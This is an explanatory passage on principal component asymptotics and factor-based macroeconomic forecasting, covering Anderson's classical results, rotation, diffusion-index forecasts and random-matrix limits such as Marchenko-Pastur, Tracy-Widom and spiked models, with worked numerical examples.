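# Principal component asymptotics and factor-based forecasting

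## What is a principal component, and how is it turned into a forecast?

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces many correlated variables with a few new ones, each a weighted combination of the originals. Karl Pearson introduced it in 1901 as a way to fit lines and planes to points, and Harold Hotelling brought it to factor analysis in 1933. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) point out in *Principal component analysis* that it remained impractical for all but very small datasets until electronic computers became common decades later.

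Economists apply PCA to panels of hundreds of monthly time series on output, jobs, prices, interest rates and orders, many of which rise and fall together. They treat the first few principal components as estimates of the common forces, or factors, behind these movements, and use them to track or predict the economy. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago has published an index built this way every month since January 2001. *Factor Models and Structural Vector Autoregressions in Macroeconomics* (Stock and Watson, 2016) describes it as the principal components estimate of the common factor in 85 measures of real activity.

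With N variables and T observations over time, an ordinary regression on all the variables needs N coefficients, and it breaks down once N exceeds T. Forecasters usually respond by picking a few predictors, but the forecast then depends on which ones they pick. Someone predicting inflation from the state of the economy, for example, has to decide whether the unemployment rate or capacity utilisation measures that state better. Factors let forecasters use all the candidates at once. Much of the theory depends on the ratio N/T, called gamma from here on.

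### Variances, eigenvalues and eigenvectors

A covariance matrix holds the variance of each variable on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair off it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that growth in industrial production has a variance of 5, growth in employment a variance of 2, and that their covariance is 2. The matrix then has rows (5, 2) and (2, 2), and a combination with weight a on production and b on employment has variance

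5a² + 4ab + 2b².

Larger weights would increase the variance without limit, so the convention is to require a² + b² = 1. The first principal component is the combination with the largest variance under this constraint. Here that variance is 6, and the weights are in the proportion 2 to 1 (0.89 on production and 0.45 on employment).

Multiplying the matrix by the vector (2, 1) gives (12, 6), which is the same vector six times as long. A vector that a matrix only stretches is an eigenvector of the matrix, and the stretching factor is its eigenvalue. Jolliffe and Cadima use a Lagrange multiplier to show that, for any covariance matrix, the unit-length weights that maximise variance must form an eigenvector, and the variance they attain is its eigenvalue. The second component maximises variance among combinations uncorrelated with the first. Here its weights are in the proportion 1 to −2 and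 its eigenvalue is 1. The eigenvalues sum to 7, as the original variances do, so the first component accounts for 6/7 of the total, or 86 per cent. Reversing every sign in an eigenvector gives another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, so two software packages can report the same component with opposite signs.

The weights depend on the units in which the variables are measured. Production gets twice the weight of employment partly because its variance is larger. The common remedy is to standardise each variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that PCA works on the correlation matrix. In the example, where the correlation is 0.63, standardising makes the weights equal and lowers the first component's share of the variance to 82 per cent. Forecasters almost always standardise macroeconomic panels because they mix percentages, indexes and dollar amounts.

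The discussion so far treats the covariance matrix as known, but in practice it must be estimated from T observations. The eigenvalues of the estimated matrix, called sample eigenvalues, differ from those of the true matrix, called population eigenvalues. For example, a sample from the process above might have variances of 5.9 and 1.1 and a covariance of 1.8. The sample eigenvalues are then 6.5 and 0.5 instead of 6 and 1, and the first eigenvector has weights in the proportion 3 to 1, about eight degrees away from the true direction. Asymptotic theory concerns the size of such errors and whether they shrink as the data accumulate.

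### The factor model

PCA needs no model; it summarises whatever data it is applied to. To speak of an estimated factor being right or wrong one needs a statement of what the factors are. A factor model writes the value of series i at date t as

xᵢₜ = λᵢ′Fₜ + eᵢₜ,

where Fₜ is a short list of r factors common to all the series, λᵢ holds the loadings (the weights with which the factors enter series i), and eᵢₜ is the idiosyncratic term, the part of the series that the common factors do not explain. Stacking all dates and series gives X = FΛ′ + e, with X a table of T rows and N columns. In the classical version the idiosyncratic terms are uncorrelated across series. Economists mostly use the approximate factor model, which allows weak correlation across series and over time, because two measures of the money supply, say, will share some movement that has nothing to do with the wider economy.

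Only X is observed. The principal components estimator picks the factors and loadings that together minimise the average squared idiosyncratic term,

(1/NT) Σᵢ Σₜ (xᵢₜ − λᵢ′Fₜ)².

This problem multiplies unknown loadings by unknown factors. If the loadings were known, an ordinary regression of each date's N values on the loadings would give that date's factors. Barigozzi (2022), in *Principal Component Analysis for High-Dimensional Approximate Factor Models in Time Series*, substitutes that regression back into the sum of squares, which leaves only the loadings to find. The solution is the r directions along which the data vary most. These are the eigenvectors of the N × N sample covariance matrix X′X/T with the r largest eigenvalues.

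The singular value decomposition gives the same answer in one step. It splits the scaled data as

X/√(NT) = UDV′ + Z,

where U (T × r) and V (N × r) have columns of unit length at right angles to one another, the diagonal matrix D holds the r largest singular values, and Z is the remainder. By a theorem of Eckart and Young from 1936, no other matrix of rank r comes closer to X/√(NT) in squared distance. Since FΛ′ is itself a matrix of rank r, UDV′ must be the least-squares fit, and it only remains to divide it between factors and loadings. One standard division is F̂ = √T·U and Λ̂ = √N·VD, where the hats mark estimates. The squares of the entries of D are the leading eigenvalues of X′X/(NT).

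They are also the leading eigenvalues of XX′/(NT), a T × T matrix. Both matrices give the same forecast, but this one is smaller when N is larger than T, so Stock and Watson recommend using it then to save computation in *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*.

### Rotation

The data do not determine how the common component divides into factors and loadings, so the division is a convention. For any invertible r × r matrix R, the factors FR with loadings Λ(R⁻¹)′ produce exactly the same common component as F with Λ. Econometricians call replacing F with FR a rotation, even when R stretches the factors as well as turning them.

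Suppose a series has the common component 0.8F₁ + 0.2F₂, where F₁ and F₂ are factors. The same component can be written as 0.5G₁ + 0.3G₂, where G₁ = F₁ + F₂ and G₂ = F₁ − F₂. No amount of data on X could show which pair is the real one, but the data can determine the space the factors span, which is the set of all their weighted combinations.

A forecast needs only that space. If the best prediction of next year's output growth is F₁ + 0.4F₂, a regression on the new pair gives 0.7G₁ + 0.3G₂, which is the same number at every date because the coefficients adjust to the rotation. This holds for least squares with all r factors included. If a forecaster keeps only the first factor, the forecast depends on the rotation, since dropping G₂ discards different information from dropping F₂.

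Removing the ambiguity takes r² restrictions. The division given above imposes F′F/T = I (uncorrelated factors with unit variance) and makes Λ′Λ diagonal. Stock and Watson adopt the main alternative, which sets Λ′Λ/N = I and lets the factors have different variances. Another approach ties each factor to a chosen series, so that a unit rise in the "oil price factor" raises the common component of the oil price by one unit. Stock and Watson stress in their 2016 chapter that this naming is also a normalisation, with no structural content of its own.

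Researchers have disputed how much indeterminacy remains after normalisation. Gersing (2024), in *Actually, There is No Rotational Indeterminacy in the Approximate Factor Model*, proves that the normalised components converge as N grows, even though adding a series to a panel generally shifts its principal directions. The proof needs the usual assumptions and loadings whose average squares and cross-products converge to a matrix with distinct eigenvalues. Up to sign, the first component tends to the strongest direction in the common space, the second to the strongest direction at right angles to it, and so on. *Revisiting Asymptotic Theory for Principal Component Estimators of Approximate Factor Models* (2023) contains the related result that, whatever factors and loadings one starts from, a single rotation, unique up to signs, leads to the same normalised version. A t-test on the coefficient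 of one estimated factor therefore refers to a definite quantity. This does not settle the factor's economic meaning, because the strongest direction in a panel depends on which series the compiler included, and a panel with fifty price series will have a different one from a panel with five.

### From factors to a forecast

The standard method is the diffusion index forecast, named after the indexes that business-cycle analysts at the National Bureau of Economic Research built to measure common movement across many series. Stock and Watson's 2002 paper *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes* applied the method to 215 monthly US series covering 1959 to 1998, and their choices became a template for later work.

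The theory assumes series without trends, so before computing the principal components they took logarithms of most series not already in rates or percentages, and replaced most series with their month-to-month changes. They made these choices by judgement, helped by plots and statistical tests. They then standardised every series and treated any value more than ten interquartile ranges from the median as missing, since such values usually reflect coding errors or events like strikes.

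The forecast itself has two steps. The first extracts k factors from the prepared panel by principal components, without reference to the variable to be forecast. The second regresses the target h months ahead on today's factors:

yʰₜ₊ₕ = αₕ + βₕ′F̂ₜ + (current and past values of y) + error.

The own-lag terms are optional, and lags of the factors can be added. For industrial production (IP), the target is growth over the whole horizon at an annual rate, (1200/h)·ln(IPₜ₊ₕ/IPₜ). If the index goes from 100 to 103 in twelve months, the target is 2.96 per cent. For consumer prices, the target is a change in inflation, measured as average annualised inflation over the next h months minus annualised inflation in the current month.

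In the second step, a forecaster in January 1970 who is predicting twelve months ahead can fit the regression only with factor values up to January 1969, because the outcomes for later values are not yet known. The forecaster then applies the fitted coefficients to the factors of January 1970. In their simulated forecasts, Stock and Watson repeated the whole sequence each month, from standardising to regression, so that no observation from after the forecast date could affect the factors.

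One could instead model how the factors evolve and iterate that model forward month by month. Stock and Watson preferred the direct regression because the alternative requires many more parameters, and the errors in estimating them might reduce accuracy more than the extra structure improves it. However, the direct method requires a separate regression for every horizon.

### Where the lags go

In the factor model above, each series responds only to factors of the same date. Economies are slower than that: a fall in demand may reach orders this month and employment the next. A dynamic factor model allows for the delay. With one dynamic factor fₜ and one lag,

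xᵢₜ = λᵢ₀fₜ + λᵢ₁fₜ₋₁ + eᵢₜ.

Ordinary PCA can handle a lagged factor if we treat the lag as a separate factor. If Fₜ is the pair (fₜ, fₜ₋₁) and λᵢ is the pair (λᵢ₀, λᵢ₁), the equation is again xᵢₜ = λᵢ′Fₜ + eᵢₜ, now with two static factors. In general, q dynamic factors with p lags become at most q(p + 1) static factors.

The number of components in a panel can therefore overstate the number of separate forces driving it. In the example, the second static factor is last month's value of the first, so it is perfectly predictable, but this is not obvious from the PCA output because PCA returns some rotation of the two factors. In applied work, the estimated numbers of static and dynamic factors are often close, as Stock and Watson note in the 2016 chapter, and some researchers set them equal.

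The static form requires a finite number of lags. If every series responded to fₜ with weights that faded geometrically, at a rate specific to that series, no finite list of static factors would reproduce the model exactly. Stock and Watson acknowledge this limitation and treat its importance as an empirical question, to be judged by the accuracy of the forecasts.

### Four ways for a panel to be large

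Exact formulas for the sampling errors of principal components are unwieldy, so statisticians study what happens as the data grow without bound and use the limit as an approximation. A panel can grow along either or both of its two dimensions. Four limits matter for factor forecasting.

| Limit | Question it answers | Data it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| N fixed, T large | How precisely does a long history determine the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a few series? | Ten interest rates over several decades |
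| N and T both large, N/T tending to a positive constant gamma | How do sample eigenvalues and eigenvectors relate to the true ones when there are about as many variables as observations? | Several hundred share returns over several hundred days |
| N and T both large, strong factors | When can estimated factors take the place of the true ones in a forecast? | A broad monthly macroeconomic panel |
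| T fixed, N large | What can one learn about factors from many series with a short history? | Thousands of share returns over a few years of months |

The two middle rows can describe the same N and T but differ in their assumptions about the factors. A factor is strong if its summed squared loadings grow in proportion to N. Each batch of new series then adds information about the factor, and its population eigenvalue grows without bound. In the proportional limit described in *PCA in High Dimensions* (Johnstone and Paul, 2018), the leading population eigenvalues stay fixed as the number of variables grows.

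A panel also changes rows as its history grows. Of the 215 series in the diffusion index study, 149 were complete over the full period. At the first simulated forecast, in January 1970, they had 133 months of history, which puts gamma at about 1.1. By the end of 1998 they had 480 months, and gamma had fallen to 0.3. The choice between the middle two limits depends on how strong the factors are, which gamma does not measure.

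## How accurate are principal components when variables are few and observations many?

The oldest of the four limits keeps N fixed and lets T grow. Most of what statisticians know about it goes back to T. W. Anderson's 1963 paper. In 1951, Anderson had found how sample eigenvectors behave when all the population eigenvalues are equal. Sugiyama (1966), in *On the Distribution of the Largest Latent Root*, credits the 1963 paper with extending this result to any covariance matrix. Anderson assumed independent observations from a multivariate normal distribution. Economic data seldom satisfy either condition, but the formulas show where the errors come from, and most of their structure still holds when the conditions fail.

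### Anderson's two limits

From here on, let λ₁ > λ₂ > … stand for the population eigenvalues rather than for loadings, and suppose that they are all positive and distinct. Statisticians also call them roots. The matching unit-length eigenvectors are v₁, v₂ and so on, and hats again mark estimates. As T grows,

√T(λ̂ⱼ − λⱼ) → normal, with mean 0 and variance 2λⱼ²,

and the errors in different roots are independent in the limit. The standard error of a root is therefore λⱼ√(2/T), which is the same percentage of every root. With T = 200 it is 10 per cent, and halving it takes 800 observations.

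If one picks the sign of v̂ⱼ that puts it on the same side as vⱼ, then

√T(v̂ⱼ − vⱼ) → normal, with mean 0 and covariance matrix Σₖ≠ⱼ [λⱼλₖ/(λⱼ − λₖ)²] vₖvₖ′.

Each term of the sum belongs to one direction in which the estimate can go wrong. The estimate v̂ⱼ leans towards vₖ by an angle (in radians) whose standard deviation is

√(λⱼλₖ) / (|λⱼ − λₖ|√T).

For a given j, the leans in different directions are independent of one another and of the errors in the roots.

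### Where the formulas come from

Both results follow from one short calculation, which is also the starting point for dependent data in Zhang and Tong's *Asymptotic Theory of Principal Component Analysis for Time Series Data* (2020). The first step is to rotate the data so that the axes lie along the population eigenvectors. The rotated variables y₁, y₂, … are the population components, which are uncorrelated and have variances λ₁, λ₂, …. Their sample covariance matrix is the true covariance matrix, which is diagonal, plus a matrix H of sampling errors.

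The diagonal entry Hⱼⱼ is the error in the sample variance of yⱼ. For normal data, yⱼ² has variance 2λⱼ², so its average over T observations has variance 2λⱼ²/T. The off-diagonal entry Hⱼₖ is essentially the average of the products yⱼyₖ, which has mean zero and variance λⱼλₖ/T. By the central limit theorem, all these averages are approximately normal, and they are uncorrelated.

Now write the sample eigenvector as 1 in position j and small numbers cₖ elsewhere, with eigenvalue λⱼ + d. Row j of the eigenvector equation reads λⱼ + Hⱼⱼ = λⱼ + d, and row k reads Hⱼₖ + λₖcₖ = λⱼcₖ, if one drops products of two small quantities. This gives

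d = Hⱼⱼ and cₖ = Hⱼₖ/(λⱼ − λₖ).

Substituting the variances of Hⱼⱼ and Hⱼₖ gives Anderson's two formulas. The dropped products are of order 1/T, so they vanish even after multiplication by √T. Androma's *Anderson's Asymptotic Normality Theorem for Sample Covariance Eigenvalues* contains an explicit bound for the roots.

The production and employment example, with population roots of 6 and 1, shows how good the approximation is. In rotated coordinates, the errors in its sample matrix are H₁₁ = 0.38 and H₁₂ = 0.84. The first-order formulas give a first sample root of 6.38 and a tilt in the first eigenvector of 0.84/5 = 0.17 radians, or 9.6 degrees. The actual root is 6.5 and the actual tilt is 8.1 degrees.

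Most of the discrepancy in the root comes from the largest dropped term, H₁₂²/(λ₁ − λ₂) = 0.14. For the largest root this term is always positive, so the largest sample root tends to be too big. Similarly, the smallest tends to be too small. The term averages λ₁λ₂/[(λ₁ − λ₂)T], which is negligible for two variables and a long history, but each additional variable adds another term. Anderson's formulas fail when N is comparable to T, according to *Statistical eigen-inference from large Wishart matrices*.

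### Why the gap between roots matters

If T = 200 and the two roots are 4 and 2, the first eigenvector has an angular standard deviation of √8/(2√200) = 0.10 radians, or a little under 6 degrees. If the second root is 3.5, the standard deviation rises to √14/(0.5√200) = 0.53 radians, or about 30 degrees.

A linear combination at an angle θ from the true first eigenvector has variance 4 − 2 sin²θ in the first case and 4 − 0.5 sin²θ in the second. At 30 degrees, the variance falls from its maximum of 4 to 3.5 in the first case, but only to 3.88 in the second. Because the variance changes so little with direction in the second case, small errors in the covariance matrix move the estimated first eigenvector a long way.

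Only the ratio of the two roots enters the formula, so doubling both changes nothing.

| λ₁/λ₂ | Standard deviation of the angle, T = 200 | T that brings it to 0.1 radians |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 radians (1.4°) | 12 |
| 4 | 0.05 radians (2.7°) | 44 |
| 2 | 0.10 radians (5.7°) | 200 |
| 1.5 | 0.17 radians (9.9°) | 600 |
| 1.14 (4 and 3.5) | 0.53 radians (30°) | 5,600 |

Collecting 5,600 monthly observations takes 467 years. The last entry in the middle column is also less reliable than the others, because the derivation assumed that H was small relative to the gap between the roots. Here the two roots have standard errors of 0.40 and 0.35, and their difference has a standard error of 0.53 around a true value of 0.5. A band of two standard deviations on either side would span 121 degrees, but two lines can be at most 90 degrees apart. The entry suggests that the sample contains little information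 about the direction, but it can hardly be interpreted as a standard error.

Close roots distort the pair of components less than they distort either one alone. The same error H₁₂ tilts v̂₁ towards v₂ and v̂₂ away from v₁ by an equal angle, so the two rotate together and, to first order, the plane they span doesn't move. The error in the plane depends on the gap between these two roots and the remaining ones. With roots of 4, 3.5 and 1 and T = 200, each of the first two estimated eigenvectors tilts out of the plane of v₁ and v₂ by only about 3 degrees. A forecaster who puts both components into the regression therefore loses little from the mixing, but one who keeps only the first, or who wants to give each component an economic name, faces the full 30-degree error in direction.

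### Equal roots

If λ₁ = λ₂, the eigenvector formula divides by zero. Every direction in the plane then has the same variance, so there is no unique first eigenvector to estimate. The data identify only the plane or, in general, the subspace belonging to the repeated root.

Anderson covered this case too, and Rabenoro and Pennec (2022) restate the theorem in full in *A geometric framework for asymptotic inference of principal subspaces in PCA*. The sample eigenvectors converge to the correct subspace at the usual rate. Their errors in each direction out of the subspace are normal, with the same standard deviation √(λⱼλₖ)/|λⱼ − λₖ| after multiplication by √T. Within the subspace, their orientation remains uniformly random, apart from the sign convention, however large T becomes. Rabenoro and Pennec also give a joint confidence region for all the principal subspaces, whatever their dimensions,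 based on distances between subspaces and a chi-squared limit.

The sample roots also lose their normal limit. For a root λ that occurs twice, they are approximately

λ + (H₁₁ + H₂₂)/2 ± √[((H₁₁ − H₂₂)/2)² + H₁₂²].

The two terms under the root sign are squares of independent normal variables with variance λ²/T, so the square root is the length of a two-dimensional normal vector. Its distribution is skewed, with a mean of about 1.25λ/√T. Because this length is never negative, sampling error always separates the estimates of equal roots.

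If both population roots were 3.75, a sample of 200 would show an average gap of 0.66 between the sample roots, more than the 0.5 between 4 and 3.5. Sample roots of 4 and 3.5 would therefore give no reason to think that the population roots differed. Tyler (1983), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of Principal Component Roots Under Local Alternatives*, gave a limiting distribution for roots that are nearly but not exactly equal, and used it to work out how often a test of equality detects small differences.

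### Confidence intervals and the test of equal roots

Because the standard error of a root is proportional to the root, its logarithm has the same variance, 2/T, whatever the root's size. An approximate 95 per cent interval is

λ̂ⱼ exp(−1.96√(2/T)) to λ̂ⱼ exp(1.96√(2/T)).

With T = 200, the confidence interval for a population root runs from 18 per cent below the sample root to 22 per cent above it. The interval is 3.3 to 4.9 for a sample root of 4, and 2.9 to 4.3 for a sample root of 3.5. It assumes that the population roots are distinct.

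Users of PCA often report the share of variance that the first q components explain. If s is that share, the variance of its estimate is approximately

(2/T) [(1 − s)²(λ₁² + … + λ_q²) + s²(the remaining λₖ² summed)] / (sum of all λ)².

For T = 200 and eigenvalues of 4 and 2, the first component's share of the variance is 67 per cent, with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

Anderson's test for a direction asks whether the first eigenvector could be some given unit vector b. In the notation used here, the statistic that Hallin, Paindaveine and Verdebout (2010), in *Optimal rank-based testing for principal components*, quote reduces to

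T Σₖ≥₂ [(λ̂₁ − λ̂ₖ)²/(λ̂₁λ̂ₖ)] (v̂ₖ′b)².

The test squares the component of b along each of the other sample eigenvectors, divides each square by the component's estimated variance, and adds the results. If b is the true direction, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. The vectors b that the test does not reject form a confidence region. In the production and employment example, where the error is eight degrees, the statistic for the true direction is 0.22T. With 12 observations it is 2.7, below the 5 per cent critical value of 3.84, so the test does not reject the true direction.

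To test whether q particular roots are equal, one compares their arithmetic mean with their geometric mean. The two coincide only when all q sample roots are the same. The likelihood-ratio statistic is

T [q ln(mean of the λ̂ₖ) − Σ ln λ̂ₖ],

and under equality it is approximately chi-squared with (q − 1)(q + 2)/2 degrees of freedom. The count comes from the q × q block of the covariance matrix that belongs to these roots. It has q(q + 1)/2 free entries in general and only one, the common variance, when the roots are equal. When the q roots are the smallest ones, replacing T with T − (2N + 11)/6 makes the approximation somewhat better in short samples.

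For two roots there are two degrees of freedom, and the 5 per cent critical value is 5.99. With T = 200, sample roots of 4 and 2 give a test statistic of 23.6, a clear rejection, while roots of 4 and 3.5 give only 0.9. At that sample size the larger root must exceed the smaller by about 41 per cent for the test to reject, and a ratio of 4 to 3.5 would require about 1,350 observations. A failure to reject is therefore weak evidence that two components are interchangeable, but better evidence that the analyst cannot distinguish them with the sample, which is usually what the analyst needs to know before interpreting either.

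### Correlation matrices

These results are for covariance matrices, but forecasters mostly work with correlation matrices. Standardising the variables fixes the diagonal of the sample matrix at 1 and changes the errors in the other entries.

The case of two variables with a correlation of r shows how sampling errors differ between correlation and covariance matrices. The roots of the correlation matrix are 1 + r and 1 − r. Its eigenvectors have no sampling error, because their weights are equal in size, with the same or opposite signs, whatever the data. The error in the first root is the error in the sample correlation, whose standard error for normal data is (1 − r²)/√T. With r = 0.63 and T = 200, that is 0.04, whereas Anderson's covariance formula would give 0.16. The second root also has a standard error of 0.04, slightly more than the covariance formula would give. The two roots must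 sum to 2, so their errors are exact opposites and the roots are no longer independent.

Morales-Jimenez, Johnstone and colleagues (2018), in *Asymptotics of eigenstructure of sample correlation matrices for high-dimensional spiked models*, give the general result. They work in the proportional limit, but setting gamma to zero in their formulas recovers the case of fixed N. For normal data the limiting variance 2λ² of a root becomes 2λ²(1 − Δ), where

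Δ = 2λ Σᵢ aᵢ⁴ − Σᵢₖ (aᵢρᵢₖaₖ)²,

aᵢ is the weight of variable i in the component and ρᵢₖ is the correlation between variables i and k. Standardising lowers the variance whenever Δ is positive, which is certain if all the correlations and all the component's weights are non-negative. A first component that measures the general level of activity often comes close to this. Much of the error in such a large root is error in the overall scale of the variables, and standardising takes that out.

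Standardising can also make a root more variable. This happens to the second root in an example where the variables fall into two equal groups, with identical variables within each group and a correlation of −r between the groups, once r exceeds 0.41. Standardising also generally makes the eigenvector errors in different directions correlated, whereas they are independent in Anderson's theory. The likelihood-ratio statistic for equal roots no longer has a chi-squared limit, so software that applies the covariance version of the test to standardised data reports the wrong significance levels.

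### Non-normal data and financial returns

The derivation used normality only to find the variances of the entries of H. The step from H to the roots and eigenvectors is algebraic and holds for any distribution. A. W. Davis used this in 1977 to extend Anderson's results for roots to non-normal data, and Tyler did the same for eigenvectors in the early 1980s.

The corrections are simplest for elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal density are ellipses, as the normal's are. Let κ be the proportion by which the fourth moment of each variable exceeds that of a normal variable with the same variance. Then Hⱼₖ has variance (1 + κ)λⱼλₖ/T and Hⱼⱼ has variance (2 + 3κ)λⱼ²/T. For the multivariate t distribution with m degrees of freedom, κ = 2/(m − 4). With eight degrees of freedom, κ is 0.5, and the standard errors are 1.22 times Anderson's for eigenvectors and 1.32 times for roots. With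 five, κ is 2, and the multiples are 1.73 and 2. With four or fewer, the fourth moment is infinite, and the estimates no longer have a normal limit at rate √T.

Hallin and colleagues describe adjusted tests that divide the statistic for a direction by 1 + κ̂ and the statistic for a share of variance by √(1 + κ̂), where κ̂ is estimated from the data. The share needs a smaller correction because an extreme draw from an elliptical distribution tends to inflate all the roots together, and the common inflation cancels when one root is divided by their sum. Outside the elliptical family, the formulas need the individual fourth moments. Fang and Krishnaiah (1982), in *Asymptotic distributions of functions of the eigenvalues of some random matrices*, derived approximations for functions of the roots, including repeated ones, and Kollo and Neudecker (1997) derived the limits for eigenvectors. Both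 papers cover covariance and correlation matrices.

These corrections matter most for share returns. Suppose a share's daily returns normally have a standard deviation of 1 per cent, and an analyst has 250 of them. A single fall of 10 per cent adds 100/250 = 0.4 to a variance of about 1. If all bank shares fall by that much on one day and other shares do not move, the variances and covariances of the bank shares all rise by 0.4, and this one observation turns the leading eigenvector towards the banks. For many shares, it is doubtful that daily returns have a finite fourth moment. If they do not, no estimate of κ can correct the formula.

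Zhang and Tong used simulations with five variables and 2,000 observations to test standard errors that assume normality. The data followed a moving average, in which each value mixes current and previous shocks. When the shocks came from a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the standard errors differed from the true spread of the eigenvector weights by 29 to 36 per cent on average. With eight degrees of freedom, they differed by 11 to 19 per cent. Zhang and Tong also tried a bootstrap, which recomputes the components on many artificial samples made by redrawing blocks of ten consecutive observations. Its estimates differed from the true spread by 1 to 12 per cent.

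Redrawing blocks also preserves the dependence between neighbouring observations. Independence is the other condition that economic data violate. Suppose the components evolve independently of one another and each carries half of its value over from one period to the next. By Zhang and Tong's formulas for normal data, the variances of roots and eigenvectors are then 1.67 times Anderson's. If each component carries over nine tenths, the variances are 9.5 times Anderson's and the standard errors about three times his. Forecasters convert series to growth rates before extracting factors, which removes much of this persistence. In simulations of less persistent normal series, Zhang and Tong found that ignoring the dependence misstated the standard errors of the weights by up to 20 per cent, but those of the variance shares by less than 0.2 percentage points.

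Their application uses daily returns on ten New York shares over 106 days, from August to December 2016. The first four components account for 78 per cent of the variance and have 40 weights between them. At the 5 per cent level, 26 of these weights differ significantly from zero with standard errors that assume normal, independent data, but only 17 do with bootstrap standard errors. With the first set of standard errors, the fourth component contrasts energy shares with technology and finance shares. With the bootstrap, only the two energy shares have significant weights in it. An investor who builds portfolios from the components would hold different shares depending on which standard errors they used. With so few days and such heavy tails, the bootstrap standard errors are also approximate, though they are more accurate than the others in simulations that resemble these data.

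Another remedy is to limit the influence of extreme observations from the start. Hallin and colleagues rescale each observation by an estimate of the distribution's shape, keep its direction, and replace its distance from the centre with a score based on the rank of that distance. A crash day then counts only as the observation farthest from the centre, however severe the crash. Their tests don't require finite moments. With suitable scores, they match Anderson's in large normal samples and have more power than the kurtosis-corrected versions for every other elliptical distribution. *ECA* (Han and Liu, 2013) uses a related rank statistic to estimate the eigenvectors themselves in panels with many variables. Both methods assume an elliptical distribution, which guarantees that the directions recovered from ranks are those of the covariance matrix. That guarantee fails if returns are skewed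 or have much heavier tails for some shares than for others.

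## What goes wrong when there are about as many variables as observations?

Anderson's derivation drops terms of order 1/T, one for each extra variable. If N grows in proportion to T, the sum of these terms does not shrink. The sample eigenvalues then converge to the wrong values, and the leading sample eigenvector stays at an angle to the true one, however large the sample.

### Large roots from pure noise

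If N independent normal variables each have variance 1, every eigenvalue of their population covariance matrix is 1. In *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis*, Johnstone (2001) drew ten observations on ten such variables and obtained sample eigenvalues ranging from 0.003 to 3.07, a factor of about a thousand, with seven of the ten below 1. The first component accounted for 41 per cent of the sample variance, although each direction accounts for only 10 per cent of the population variance.

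If an analyst fixes the weights of a combination in advance, its sample variance will be close to 1, with a standard error of √(2/T). PCA instead chooses all N weights to maximize the sample variance, so the result can reflect many accidental correlations at once and overstate the true variance. Minimizing the sample variance understates it for the same reason, and when N exceeds T, some combinations do not vary in the sample at all.

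Marchenko and Pastur found the limiting distribution of the roots in 1967. As N and T grow with N/T tending to gamma (γ in the formulas), the proportion of sample roots near x approaches the density

f(x) = √[(b₊ − x)(x − b₋)] / (2πγx), for x between b₋ = (1 − √γ)² and b₊ = (1 + √γ)².

If gamma is above 1, a fraction 1 − 1/gamma of the roots are exactly zero and the density describes the others. The roots have mean 1 for every gamma, and their variance is gamma. They range from 0.81 to 1.21 when gamma is 0.01, from 0.25 to 2.25 when it is 0.25, and from 0 to 4 when it is 1. A thousand observations on a thousand variables give the same range as a hundred on a hundred.

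If Stock and Watson's 149 complete series, once standardised, were independent noise, the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix would be about 4.2 at the first forecast, in January 1970, and about 2.4 at the end of 1998. An eigenvalue of 3 would therefore have been little evidence of a factor in January 1970.

### The Tracy-Widom law

The Marchenko-Pastur density locates the largest noise root near b₊ but does not give its sampling distribution. Johnstone proved that for normal noise

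Tλ̂₁ ≈ μ + σW,

with μ = (√(T−1) + √N)² and σ = (√(T−1) + √N)(1/√(T−1) + 1/√N)^(1/3). The random variable W follows the Tracy-Widom law of order 1, which Craig Tracy and Harold Widom had found for the largest eigenvalue of a random symmetric matrix. Its distribution function is

F₁(s) = exp{−½ ∫ₛ^∞ [q(x) + (x − s)q(x)²] dx},

where q solves the differential equation q″ = xq + 2q³ and approaches a standard special function, the Airy function, for large x. Analysts look the values up as they would for a chi-squared test. The law has a mean of −1.21 and a standard deviation of 1.27, with 5 per cent of its probability above 0.98 and 1 per cent above 2.02.

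For N = T = 100, the largest noise root lies between 3.61 and 4.09 nine times in ten. Its spread shrinks like T^(−2/3), faster than the usual T^(−1/2). Johnstone's heuristic explanation is that the density falls to zero near b₊ like the square root of the distance from b₊, so the expected number of roots within d of b₊ is proportional to N·d^(3/2). That number is about one when d is of order N^(−2/3), which sets the spacing of the top few roots.

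The approximation works even in small samples. In 10,000 simulated samples of five observations on five variables, the largest root fell below the law's 95 per cent point 94.8 per cent of the time. The approximation was much less accurate in the lower tail, but tests for a large root do not use that tail. For ten observations on ten variables, Johnstone (2006), in *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices*, calculates that pure noise produces a root larger than 4.25 about 6 per cent of the time, even though the Marchenko-Pastur edge is 4.

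Rejections also need careful interpretation. In the 2001 paper, Johnstone examined 162 recordings of one speech sound, each measured at 256 points. Three roots were much larger than the rest. The fourth was 3,447, while equal-variance noise would exceed 1,768 only 1 per cent of the time, and the test kept rejecting down to the twelfth root. Further factors could explain this, but so could noise whose variance differs by direction, because the test's null hypothesis is that all the remaining population roots are equal.

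### One spike

Now suppose one population root, ℓ, is greater than 1 and the others are still 1. Johnstone called a covariance matrix with a few such large roots a spiked model. A factor model has this form if its single factor and its uncorrelated idiosyncratic terms all have variance 1. Then ℓ is 1 plus the sum of the squared loadings. For example, if 200 series each have a loading of 0.1, ℓ is 3, although the factor explains only about 1 per cent of the variance of each series.

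Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found a threshold at 1 + √γ. If ℓ is at or below it, the largest sample root tends to (1 + √γ)², exactly as it would with no spike. If ℓ is above it,

λ̂₁ → ℓ + γℓ/(ℓ − 1).

Below the threshold, the largest root has the same limit and the same limiting distribution of fluctuations as in pure noise, so it carries no information about the spike. At the threshold, the limit is still the same, but the fluctuations follow a different distribution.

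Baik and colleagues worked with complex-valued normal data, which arise in wireless communication. For real data, Debashis Paul's *Asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for a large dimensional spiked covariance model* (2007) gives the corresponding normal limit above the threshold. The variance of the largest root is then approximately 2ℓ²[1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²]/T, which is smaller than Anderson's 2ℓ²/T.

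Suppose γ = 1 and ℓ = 3. The threshold is 2, so the spike is detectable, and the sample root tends to 3 + 3/2 = 4.5. With T = 200 its standard error is 0.26. Anderson's 95 per cent interval around a sample root of 4.5 runs from 3.7 to 5.5, which excludes the true value of 3. If N grows along with T, more data narrows the interval around 4.5 instead of 3.

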